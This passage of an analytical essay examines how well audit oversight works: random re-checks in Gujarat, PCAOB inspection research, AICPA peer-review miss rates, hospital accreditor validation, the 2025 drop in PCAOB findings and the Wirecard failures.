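- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

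Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows how many readings for particulates (soot and dust) were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Independent readings just below the limit |
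|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but independent readings showed that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them, as the 39% in the table shows.

The improvement extended to readings that nobody re-checked. Over the two years, the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant was 15 percentage points lower under the new rules. If only the re-checked fifth had changed, reported compliance in that fifth would have had to fall by 75 percentage points. Auditors also could not treat that fifth differently, because they did not know which readings would be re-checked.

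Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so they clearly knew how to measure pollution. Learning would have improved their work at both kinds of plant, whereas the incentives changed their behaviour mainly where they applied. However, there is tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently repeated their readings at such a plant, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

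The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. The difference came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and part of it was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

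The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit tenfold. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. In the deterrence condition, better auditing raised r, but K was still close to zero for small violations.

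So the experiment made audits more accurate and reduced pollution. It can't show how much the random re-checks contributed, because they were combined with random assignment of auditors, central payment and, later, bonuses for accuracy. The researchers expected re-checks alone to have a weak effect, because auditors known for leniency would still win more business. The bonuses seem to have had a separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but all the auditors there became eligible at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

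The PCAOB re-checks auditors' work but lacks most of the other measures used in Gujarat. US companies still choose and pay their auditors. Inspectors also review a smaller share of the work than the 20% re-checked in Gujarat. Because they read a file instead of repeating the measurement, they are less likely to recognise a false result.

### What auditors do after an inspection

Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, worked at the PCAOB for two years and had access to confidential records of which audits it inspected from 2003 to 2013. For the eight largest firms, he also had the hours each audit team worked from 2008 to 2013. The PCAOB reviewed his reports to prevent him from publishing non-public details, but it could not stop him from publishing an unwelcome result.

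When inspectors reported a significant deficiency in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, compared with clients whose audits had not been inspected. Partners spent 20% more. Two years later, the client was less likely to restate its accounts, which is some evidence that the extra effort improved the work. Some firms had argued that the findings were only differences of judgement or minor gaps in documentation, but Kellogg Insight reports Aobdia's reply that partners would not have put in so much extra time merely to fix documentation.

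Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* reports that teams also spent more hours on uninspected audits if the same office or partner had received a finding on another audit. This is the most direct evidence that US inspections change audits that inspectors do not review. But it concerns effort, and more hours do not always mean a better audit. It also doesn't separate deterrence from learning, because a partner who has just received a finding knows more about what inspectors want and may also expect them back. Learning probably plays some part, since financial reporting improved most where the inspectors had also criticised the firm's quality-control system.

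A clean inspection had the opposite effect. Audit quality fell the following year, and hours fell the year after that. One reason may be that inspectors are less likely to return soon to an audit that has passed. Another is that the firm may have learned that it was doing more than the inspectors required, and cut back. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry showed no such decline, perhaps because their clients pay for work above the minimum.

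These results could partly reflect ordinary year-to-year variation. A team is more likely to receive a finding after an unusually bad year, and it would probably do somewhat better the next year anyway. A team that passes after an unusually good year would probably do somewhat worse. Such variation is a less convincing explanation for the extra hours in the rest of the office.

About 72% of inspected audits passed. If a large firm performs 1,000 audits and 50 are inspected, about 36 teams might relax after passing and 14 might improve after failing. The overall effect of inspection depends mostly on how it changes the 950 audits that are not inspected. Aobdia believes the overall effect is positive and suggests that more random inspections would discourage teams from relaxing after a pass.

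Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied audits of companies' internal controls, where audit firms had a reason not to improve. Better procedures cost more, which tends to raise fees, and they uncover more weaknesses that the auditor has to report. Higher fees and more reported weaknesses both make the client more likely to dismiss the auditor. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits* still concludes that inspections improved these audits by prompting firms to correct their procedures. Because the improvement followed criticism, it is evidence of learning more than of deterrence.

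### Countries that kept inspectors out

Every US firm that audits public companies is subject to PCAOB inspection, so researchers have no uninspected US firms to compare them with. They can find uninspected firms abroad, because some governments have refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, even though the PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of an SEC-registered company, wherever the auditor works.

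Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to study foreign companies listed in the United States. He looked at outcomes such as whether auditors expressed doubt that a company could survive (a going-concern warning) or reported weaknesses in its internal controls. He found that auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors did better work by these measures, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

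These outcomes are more informative than hours because they concern what auditors told investors. But an auditor who fears inspectors may issue warnings too readily. Lamoreaux compared countries by whether inspectors had access, so the benefit may come from the threat of inspection as well as from what inspectors found.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. American inspectors have no authority over the audits of such companies, yet those audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. Fear of inspection does not easily explain this improvement. More likely, auditors applied to all their clients what they had learned from inspections of a few.

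*Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, by contrast, found that the threat of inspection affected companies' borrowing more than inspection itself did. It also studied companies that were not listed in the United States, but it examined their borrowing rather than their audits. The two results are compatible if lenders gain confidence as soon as an auditor becomes subject to inspection, while the auditor's methods change only after inspectors have visited. If so, some of the lenders' confidence comes before the improvement that would justify it.

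### What investors noticed

Most investors will never see an audit file, but their reaction to a company's results shows how far they believe them. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured this reaction when the PCAOB replaced the old system of peer review, in which audit firms inspected one another. Leaving out the control variables, their measure is the slope b in

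share price change = a + b × earnings surprise.

The earnings surprise is the difference between the company's reported profit and the profit analysts had forecast. The price change is the stock's movement over three days around the announcement, minus the market's movement. If investors trust the figures more, the same surprise should move the price further, whether the news is good or bad.

The researchers compared 4,289 companies that had US auditors with 579 foreign companies that were listed in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Share prices became almost 20% more responsive to earnings surprises at the companies with US auditors, relative to the others, so a surprise that used to move a share by 5% would now move it by almost 6%. The change was small and uncertain after the PCAOB's first, limited inspections in 2003 and clearer after full inspections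 in 2004.

The law that created the PCAOB also changed much else in corporate reporting, so the timing alone proves little. Gipper and colleagues therefore ran a second test on small US audit firms, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. They compared clients of firms already inspected with clients of firms still waiting, and again investors reacted more strongly after inspection. The main result was even stronger for companies exempt from the law's requirement for an audit of internal controls, and it did not come mainly from former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

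Investors did not know which audits the PCAOB had inspected, so their extra trust extended to all of an inspected firm's clients. That suggests they expected the benefits to spread beyond the inspected audits. The study measures investors' trust, so it can't show whether the uninspected audits improved. It also can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the new standards and penalties introduced with them. The researchers acknowledge that the strength of the result depends partly on how they treated extreme earnings surprises.

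In work published in 2020, Shroff, an accounting researcher at MIT, looked at what companies do with such trust. The PCAOB began inspecting auditors outside the United States in 2005. Reporting quality improved first, but investors apparently did not notice until the PCAOB published its inspection report, which typically took more than two years, according to MIT Sloan. This delay let Shroff separate the effect of being believed from the effect of reporting more accurately.

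After an auditor received a report without deficiencies, its clients raised extra capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Like the investors' reactions, this is evidence that clean reports made auditors more credible, but it doesn't show how well they did the work. If inspectors opened only a few files, a clean report may have earned the auditor more trust than such a small sample could justify.

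The evidence from loan contracts is less clear. Shroff's descriptive evidence suggests that inspections led lenders to use more financial covenants, which are promises by the borrower to keep certain accounting figures within limits. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing* reports fewer and looser covenants. Lenders who trust the accounts might write more terms that depend on them, or decide they need fewer safeguards. Either change could be a sign of trust, so the number of covenants is a poor measure of it.

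### Whether effort merely moves

A firm has a limited number of experienced auditors. If they spend more time on files that inspectors are likely to open, they may spend less on the others, so inspection could make uninspected work worse. Christensen and colleagues found signs of this in small offices, where auditors neglected clients with lower inspection risk.

The clearest evidence for this objection comes from audit firms' internal inspections. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that these are often predictable at large US firms. According to an earlier draft, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, partners can predict both when reviewers will inspect them and which of their audits the reviewers will choose. Their teams concentrate effort on that audit, which makes a good rating more likely. Aobdia and Petacchi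 report that effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating.

Financial reporting improved somewhat in the year of the inspection, so the extra effort was sometimes useful. But in the earlier draft, Aobdia and Petacchi found an improvement only where the firm's internal inspection programme was effective. They thought teams at other firms had probably just produced more documentation.

Predictable reviews also weaken the argument that a firm will police itself. In the example above, a loss of $163,000 was enough to deter a team when the firm reviewed audits at random, compared with $800,000 without those reviews. If a partner can tell which audit the firm's reviewers will take, the partner's other audits face only the outside inspectors, and the loss needed to deter the team on those audits returns to $800,000.

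Other evidence suggests that inspection can also increase effort on work that is never inspected. Aobdia found extra hours on uninspected audits as well as inspected ones, and the clients that Fung and colleagues studied were outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction. In Gujarat, auditors could have compensated for honest readings under the new rules by reporting even less honestly at plants under the old rules, but reported pollution at those plants stayed roughly flat for two years. The auditors were already doing so little there that they may have had no effort left to withdraw.

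These results conflict less than they appear to. Teams move effort towards a file when they expect someone to open it, and they seem to spread effort more widely after inspectors have found something wrong. However, Aobdia compared hours between audits, so the study could record an improvement even if a firm's total effort had not changed. This could happen if the firm moved staff from an office with no findings to one that had just been criticised, because the second office would gain hours relative to the first.

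If stricter auditors stop managers of audited companies from adjusting the accounts, the managers may instead change how they run the business, for example by cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Accountants call this real earnings management. It could leave a company worse off even though its accounts are accurate. *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight* (Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow, 2024) examined it as a possible harm of PCAOB inspection, using the different dates on which foreign governments admitted the inspectors.

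### How many inspections deterrence needs

Most of this research compares having an inspection regime with not having one, often in the regime's first years. It provides much less evidence on whether inspectors should open 25 audits or 64. In the other Gujarat experiment, the regulator doubled its inspections of plants and compliance improved only slightly, so extra inspections can have a much smaller effect than having inspections at all.

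Recent inspection results don't show whether inspection changes the work that is never inspected. The PCAOB says that the lower deficiency rates of 2024 followed its efforts to make firms reverse the rise after the pandemic, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the largest firms' results had been improving for several years before deficiency rates fell sharply in 2025. The deficiency rate among random selections halved in 2024, which could be due to deterrence or learning, but also to firms recovering from the pandemic.

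Under the deterrence condition, the fewer audits are inspected, the more a team must stand to lose if its poor work is caught. At a firm with 1,000 audits, if inspectors recognise half of the poor work they inspect, cutting random inspections from 64 to 25 raises the loss needed to deter a team from about 31 times its gain from poor work to 80 times. A firm could make up the difference with its own reviews, but only if its partners can't guess which audits those reviews will cover.

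## How often the reviewers themselves are wrong

Several of the calculations so far have assumed, for illustration, that inspectors miss half the bad audits they open. Inspectors can't work out the real rate from their own records, because a bad audit they passed looks the same there as a good one. To find the rate, someone else has to examine the same audits again.

### How to check a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 audits, faults 20 and passes 80. An expert then reads all 100, agrees that the 20 are bad and finds another 12 bad ones among the 80. The reviewer missed 12 of the 32 bad audits, a miss rate of 38%. But someone relying on a pass needs to know what share of the passed audits are bad, which is 12 of 80, or 15%.

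If re-reading every audit is impractical, the expert should draw a random sample from all the audits the reviewer judged, including those the reviewer faulted, since some of those may be false alarms. The reviewer shouldn't know in advance which audits the expert will read. Ideally the expert also doesn't know the reviewer's verdict, because an expert who knows it may defer to it or look for reasons to overturn it. It helps to give some audits to two experts separately. If the experts often disagree with each other, their disagreements with the reviewer are weaker evidence that the reviewer was wrong.

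Experts make mistakes too. If an expert misses bad audits at random, the reviewer's estimated miss rate is still about right, because the reviewer will have caught the usual share of the bad audits the expert does find. But some faults are hard for anyone to see. If the expert and the reviewer both miss them, they are never counted, and the estimate is too low. An expert who finds fault with sound audits makes the estimate too high by counting misses that never happened.

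### Peer reviewers of US accounting firms

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) runs a peer review programme for about 17,700 US accounting firms, mainly covering work outside the PCAOB's remit. Every three years, outside accountants review a selection of each firm's engagements. If the firm audits employee benefit plans or recipients of federal grants, the selection must include some of that work.

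AICPA has experts re-examine some of these compulsory selections in a programme called enhanced oversight. It tells the peer reviewer only after they have submitted their review. The expert reads the same accounts and working papers, and reports any material faults the peer reviewer missed. A task force then checks that the faults really are material, and the peer reviewer can object. AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) gives the results for randomly chosen reviews, from which the miss rates follow:

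| Year | Engagements re-examined | Bad, according to experts | Missed by peer reviewers | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 85 | 47 | 21 | 45% |
| 2016 | 41 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2017 | 54 | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| 2018 | 95 | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| 2019 | 77 | 44 | 9 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| 2023 | 62 | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| 2024 (incomplete) | 53 | 16 | 6 | 38% |

The pandemic interrupted the programme in 2020, and AICPA drew no random sample in 2021. The 2024 sample was about three quarters complete, so its figures may have changed in AICPA's *2025 Annual Report on Oversight* (2026).

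Over the eight years, peer reviewers missed 88 of 252 bad engagements, or 35%. The AICPA says its oversight and training have improved their performance. The miss rate fell from 45% in 2015 to 20% in 2019, which fits that claim, but by 2023 it had risen to 48%. Experts found only 23 bad engagements that year, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 67%. The experts were also checking more by then, because since 2021 they have read all of a grant recipient's audit instead of only the part that dealt with federal money.

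From 2022 to 2024, the experts re-examined 196 randomly selected engagements. They judged 75 bad, of which peer reviewers had caught 48. Peer reviewers therefore passed at most 148 engagements, including the 27 bad ones they missed, so at least 18% of their passes were wrong by the experts' standard. The published figures don't include how often peer reviewers faulted engagements that the experts thought were sound.

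The experts also re-examine some reviews chosen for risk. In 2015, peer reviewers had missed 41 of the 57 bad engagements in that group, or 72%. Targeting was evidently good at finding weak reviews, so the 60% miss rate implied by AICPA's combined figures for that year overstates the rate for peer reviewers in general.

The committees that approve peer reviews can also miss errors. In 2024, observers read the papers for 199 reviews that were due for approval, and their comments led committees to delay or defer 19 of them. The observers chose reviews partly by risk, so this share probably overstates the problem across the programme.

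### Audits of benefit plans and federal grants

US law requires most employee benefit plans with more than 100 participants to have an annual audit. The Department of Labor occasionally reads the working papers from a random sample of these audits. Its *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015) covered 400 of the 81,162 audits for plan years that began in 2011 and estimated that 39% of all plan audits had major deficiencies, with a 95% interval of 32% to 46%. Its *Audit Quality Study* (2023) covered 307 of the 86,863 audits for plan years that began in 2020 and estimated the rate at 30%, give or take about five points.

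The Department also looked up each firm's peer review. In the later study, 96 of the 105 deficient audits (91%) came from firms that had passed their peer review. The Department concluded that peer review does not help identify deficient plan audits.

Firms that had passed peer review carried out 295 of the 307 audits in the sample, so they would have accounted for most of the deficient audits even if peer review worked quite well. The 91% is therefore not a miss rate. The deficiency rate for each review result is more useful. A third of the audits by firms that had passed were deficient, compared with seven of the ten by firms that had "passed with deficiencies". Clients may therefore learn something from a firm's peer review result, but ten audits are too few to be sure, and none of the ten came from the firms that did the most plan audits, which generally did them best.

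The peer reviewer may also never have seen the audit that the U.S. Department of Labor read. The 2015 study came closer to a true re-examination for firms that audited only one or two plans, because the peer reviewer had probably read the same audit. The Department reported that 52% of these firms' deficient audits had a clean peer review, but it had divided the 49 such audits by all 95 audits in the group, including the sound ones. The later study divides by the 72 deficient audits and gets 68%.

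Even this figure doesn't show that peer reviewers overlooked the faults. The AICPA argues that one poor engagement in a minor line of a firm's work may not justify a worse result for the whole firm. The reviewer can tell the firm's leaders about the fault privately and still pass the firm, so a client choosing an auditor for its pension plan would see only the pass.

Federal inspectors general did a similar exercise for single audits, which are audits of organisations that spend federal grants. In the National Single Audit Sampling Project, published in 2007, reviewers read the working papers for a random sample of 208 out of about 38,500 audits. They estimated that 49% of all single audits were acceptable, 16% had faults that limited their reliability, and just over a third were unacceptable. Larger audits were better, and the acceptable audits covered about 93% of the federal money in the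 sample.

The project measured auditors' errors, not peer reviewers', but it offers a rough check on the peer reviewers' figures. In 2024, peer reviewers judged 33% of the single audits they read to be bad. If they missed 35% of the bad ones, as reviewers did in AICPA's random samples, the true rate would be about 51%. That is close to the share that fell short in 2007, although the standards and the selection of audits differed.

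### Hospital accreditors

Many US hospitals qualify for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, by satisfying a private accreditor instead of a government inspector. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) checks the accreditors through validation surveys, in which state inspectors visit a sample of the same hospitals soon after the accreditor's visit. The "disparity rate" is the share of these hospitals where the state inspectors find a serious deficiency that the accreditor did not find but that was probably there at the time.

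The disparity rate divides the accreditor's misses by all the sampled hospitals, including those with no serious deficiencies, so it is not the accreditor's miss rate. Suppose state inspectors visit 100 hospitals and find serious deficiencies at 45, and the accreditor missed 40 of those 45. The disparity rate is 40% (40 of 100), but the miss rate is 89% (40 of 45). If hospitals improved until only 20 had serious deficiencies, and the accreditor still missed 89% of them, the disparity rate would fall to 18% without the accreditor getting any better.

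Health Facilities Management's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022* reports that the overall disparity rate for hospitals fell by 5% in fiscal year 2019. State inspectors found serious deficiencies most often in the physical environment, which includes fire safety. PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress* quotes CMS's conclusion that accreditors missed a significant number of these physical environment deficiencies.

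CMS was also trying another method that year, in 30 surveys. Observers went along with the accreditor's team and scored its skill and knowledge, and no state inspectors came afterwards. CMS used these scores in its disparity data. Watching a team can show why it misses things, which a second survey cannot. But a team that knows CMS is watching will probably take more care than usual, and the observers may overlook the same faults as the team.

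Results take years to appear. CMS posted its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), which covers fiscal year 2021, in September 2025. CMS has also proposed to redefine the disparity rate and to judge accreditors on separate process and outcome rates, according to the Federal Register (2024). A new definition could make later results hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Whether the second look is fair or just stricter

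A stricter reader will find more faults than a lenient one even if the lenient one was right. If all 27 misses in AICPA's 2022 to 2024 figures were the experts' mistakes, the experts would have wrongly faulted 18% of the sound engagements. That is hard to believe, because a task force checks every finding and the peer reviewer can object. A smaller error rate is quite possible, especially as AICPA doesn't say the experts work without knowing the peer reviewer's verdict. If they wrongly faulted 5% of sound engagements, the real miss rate would be about 30% instead of 36%.

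The Labor Department's method is more open to this criticism. In the later study, its reviewers graded 17 areas of each audit and rated the whole audit deficient if any one area had a major fault. If they wrongly found a major fault in just 2% of sound areas, they would rate 29% of audits that were sound in every area as deficient. The Department also had a motive to find faults, since it was asking for more power over plan auditors.

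But strict reviewing can't explain most of what the Department found. The deficiency rate was 70% at firms that audited one or two plans and 17% at firms that audited 100 or more. If the reviewers had been faulting sound audits at random, the rates would have been much closer. The faults were also concentrated in areas specific to benefit plans, such as participant data and contributions, where an inexperienced auditor would be expected to make mistakes.

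The Department used AICPA's own guide as its standard. AICPA said it took the 2015 findings seriously (Journal of Accountancy, 2015). *Be prepared* reports that AICPA also drew its own statistical sample of plan audits and agreed with the Department's assessment. This is fairly strong evidence that the standard was fair, because the profession had good reason to want a lower figure.

Peer reviewers seem to be much more lenient than the Department. They have to read at least one plan audit at every firm that does any, so small firms' work makes up more of what they read than it would in a random sample of audits. The Department's rates by size of firm imply that if it had read one plan audit at each of the 4,300 firms that did them in 2020, it would have found major deficiencies in about 56%. From 2022 to 2024, peer reviewers faulted 22% of the plan audits they read. Part of the gap may be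 real improvement, since a new standard for plan audits applied from plan year 2021. Peer reviewers also read more than one plan audit at some firms, probably the larger and better ones, which would lower the rate at which they find fault.

Hospitals are harder to re-examine fairly than audits. An audit file should stay the same once the firm has closed it, but a fire door that worked during the accreditor's visit may be broken when the state inspector arrives. CMS tries to exclude these newer faults, so it has to judge whether each fault already existed when the accreditor visited.

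### The fall in US findings in 2025

A reviewer who is too strict can still show whether audits are getting better, as long as the strictness stays constant. The central question about the PCAOB's 2025 results is whether its inspectors' strictness changed, because the PCAOB publishes no miss rate for them. The table combines figures from Accounting Today and Thomson Reuters on audits with Part I.A deficiencies at the six largest firms.

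| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four together | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
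| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

Chance is an implausible explanation for the Big Four's combined fall from 2024 to 2025. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, wrote the sceptical article in the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He puts the probability that random variation produced the fall at one in 14,000. He again had an AI model calculate the figure, then checked it. The three remaining explanations are that the audits got better, the PCAOB became more lenient, or its inspectors chose easier material.

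Audits may have improved. The Big Four's deficiency rate was already falling in 2024, and BDO and Grant Thornton improved too. The PCAOB found fewer deficiencies in its separate inspections of broker-dealer audits in 2025, with most of the decline at the largest audit firms, according to Accounting Today. But the same decline would occur if inspectors had gone easier on large firms.

The results from other countries don't show a similar improvement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members every year about their inspections of firms in the six largest global networks, which include the Big Four. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators from 52 jurisdictions contributed to the 2025 survey and that 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding. The rate was 47% in 2014, fell to 26% in 2022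 and has risen every year since. If new technology had transformed auditing across these networks, the global rate should have begun to fall. However, the national firms in a network have their own staff and may adopt new tools at different times. IFIAR's members also don't all count findings as the PCAOB does, and the global rate could have risen because regulators became stricter.

Kramer's case that the PCAOB's findings became softer rests mainly on the pressure the PCAOB was under. The SEC had replaced all but one of its Board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The Big Four's 2025 rate was 8%. Kramer calculates that it would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, if the firms had continued to improve along their earlier trend. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement alongside that year's reports, but none to explain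 this larger one.

Kramer also points to the dates of the reports. A year earlier, the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day. This time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the Board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one. Kramer thinks the delays may mean that firms persuaded the Board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings.

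The dates are weak evidence. Deloitte's rate fell by two thirds even though its report was among the first. The timing of the fall is also evidence against the new Board having created it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the PCAOB's acting chair said in December 2025 that preliminary results already showed fewer Part I.A findings at the six largest firms and at other annually inspected firms. The new chairman took office two months later. The new Board could still have removed further findings, and inspectors who feared for their jobs could have raised fewer concerns during 2025.

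Kramer's trend lines rest on only two or three years of results. But if they are right about how much the audits improved, the PCAOB must have passed about half of the audits it would have faulted a year earlier. Kramer calls any explanation for the fall in faulted audits speculative, but he finds it even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to four firms improving at once.

The mix of random and risk-based selections at PwC probably didn't change much in 2025, because the random share was typical of annually inspected firms in recent years. But inspectors might have chosen easier clients within the risk-based group, or read fewer or simpler parts of each audit. At EY, they found one deficiency in the 42 audits where they reviewed revenue and none in the 20 where they reviewed inventory, but these counts don't show how closely they looked.

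### How to tell the explanations apart

The best test would be for outside experts to re-read audits from both years, applying the same standard and not knowing what the inspectors had concluded. If the experts found about as many bad audits in 2025 as in 2024, the PCAOB must have become more lenient. If they found far fewer, either the audits had improved or inspectors had chosen easier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of bad audits from 20% to 8%, the experts would need about 130 files from each year, about half the Big Four audits the PCAOB inspected.

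The PCAOB could test more easily whether selection had changed by publishing separate 2025 rates for random and risk-based selections, as it did for earlier years, because choosing easier clients would have lowered only the risk-based rate. It would also help to know how many areas inspectors read in each audit and how long they spent on them.

To find out whether the Board or the SEC removed findings, someone would have to compare the draft reports with the final ones. Kramer points out that audit firms may show these documents to their clients' audit committees, and suggests questions for the committees and Congress to ask. If the drafts matched the final reports, that would rule out late intervention, but inspectors might still have been more lenient when they read the files.

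### What a deficiency means

Auditors object that these disputes give deficiencies too much weight, since deficiencies rarely lead to restatements. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) states that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement.

The 312 audits are all those that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms. The PCAOB reported no Part I.A deficiency in 273 of them, so there was little reason to expect a restatement in those. If the restatement came from one of the 39 deficient audits, the rate among those was 2.6%, not 0.3%. The Center for Audit Quality also says that deficiencies at the six firms declined by 13%, which understates the improvement. Their combined deficiency rate roughly halved, falling about 13 percentage points from 26% to 12.5%.

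A low restatement rate doesn't show that deficiencies are harmless, because most companies' accounts would be materially correct even without a good audit. Suppose one company in 50 drafts accounts with a serious error that a proper audit would catch. Thirty-nine companies would then have an average of 0.8 such errors, so one restatement is about what we would expect if the 39 deficient audits had caught none of them.

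Some errors may also never come to light. After a finding, the audit firm can go back and do the missing work, but neither the firm nor its client wants to discover that the accounts were wrong.

Still, the industry has a point about harm. Even if every error had come to light, an investor in a company with a deficient audit would usually have been relying on sound accounts. A deficiency rate measures how often auditors did too little work, not the share of investors who were misled.

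Restatements are too rare to replace deficiencies as a measure of inspection results. With one restatement among 39 deficient audits, the underlying rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. A change from one restatement to two, or to none, would be almost no evidence of whether audits had improved.

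## What sampling and process review miss

The miss rates in the AICPA's programme cover faults that an expert could find by reading the same file again. Several well-known oversight failures were harder to catch because the reviewers never opened the file, the file was false, or the proof was elsewhere.

### A disaster outside the sample

Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half its revenue and most of its profits did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). About €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in trust accounts was missing. EY had given Wirecard's accounts clean audit opinions for about ten years.

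Three German bodies might have noticed. APAS, the audit inspectorate, inspected EY as a second-tier overseer. A panel called FREP examined the accounts of listed companies. BaFin, the financial regulator, was a second-tier overseer of FREP because it could take over an examination if it seriously doubted FREP's work.

APAS reviewed 245 audits from mid-2016 to the end of 2019, 141 of them at the Big Four, according to *Zur Rolle der Wirtschaftsprüfer im Wirecard-Skandal*, the German government's August 2020 answer to questions from members of parliament. That is about ten audits a year at each Big Four firm. According to the members, each company's audit was reviewed once every ten years on average. If APAS had chosen audits at random at that rate, it would have had a 27% chance of reviewing at least one of EY's three Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018.

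The government said it did not know which audits APAS had sampled, because the law makes it a crime for APAS staff to disclose what an inspection covered. It also said that APAS inspections are meant to deter poor auditing in general, and that they do not repeat any part of an audit or aim to find errors in a company's accounts.

An inspector who read the right part of the file would probably have had questions. A KPMG partner who led a special investigation of Wirecard told parliament that for 2016 to 2018 there were no bank documents for the accounts supposedly holding much of the cash, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog reports EY to prosecutors over Wirecard audit*. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* reports that parliament's investigator found EY had missed signs of fraud in the 2014 to 2016 audits and had relied on executives'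 verbal assurances on key questions. The investigator worked from 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails, and he knew the money was missing. An ordinary inspector would have had much less time and might have reviewed the work on revenue or goodwill instead of cash.

APAS also reviewed EY's processes, examining its quality-control system in every annual inspection, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ermittlungen der APAS zu den Jahres- und Konzernabschlüssen der Wirecard AG* (2021). Either those reviews found nothing that would have exposed the flaws in the Wirecard audits, or APAS found something and had to keep it secret. After Wirecard collapsed, APAS judged EY's opinions "objectively inaccurate" and faulted the firm's internal quality controls, PYMNTS reports. In 2023 it fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany. EY dropped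 its appeal but said it did not agree with all the findings.

### In the sample, and still missed

FREP selected Wirecard's 2014 accounts through its system of sampling and rotation, examined them and found no error. Members of parliament reported that Munich prosecutors dated the start of the sham revenue to 2014. If the prosecutors were right, FREP may have passed accounts that were already false.

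ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) explains how this happened. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, concluded that FREP had set the scope of its examination badly and should have looked harder at matters central to Wirecard's business, such as the money customers owed. FREP should also have been more sceptical when journalists and whistleblowers made allegations during the examination, and done more work on those allegations.

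FREP did not examine Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017, although the allegations continued. Under its method, it could select a company because of a specific sign of wrongdoing, or put riskier companies in a pool and draw some at random. ESMA judged that the press reports should have raised Wirecard's chances of selection under either rule. Every company in the pool had the same chance of being drawn, whatever its size. ESMA recommended favouring the riskiest companies and giving more weight to the damage an error could do.

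ESMA's reviewers knew the outcome, and they say that they challenged one another to guard against hindsight. Their criticism of selection is convincing because the allegations were public at the time. It is harder to know what an examination of the 2015 accounts would have found, since FREP had already examined one year's accounts without finding an error.

### Evidence that is not in the file

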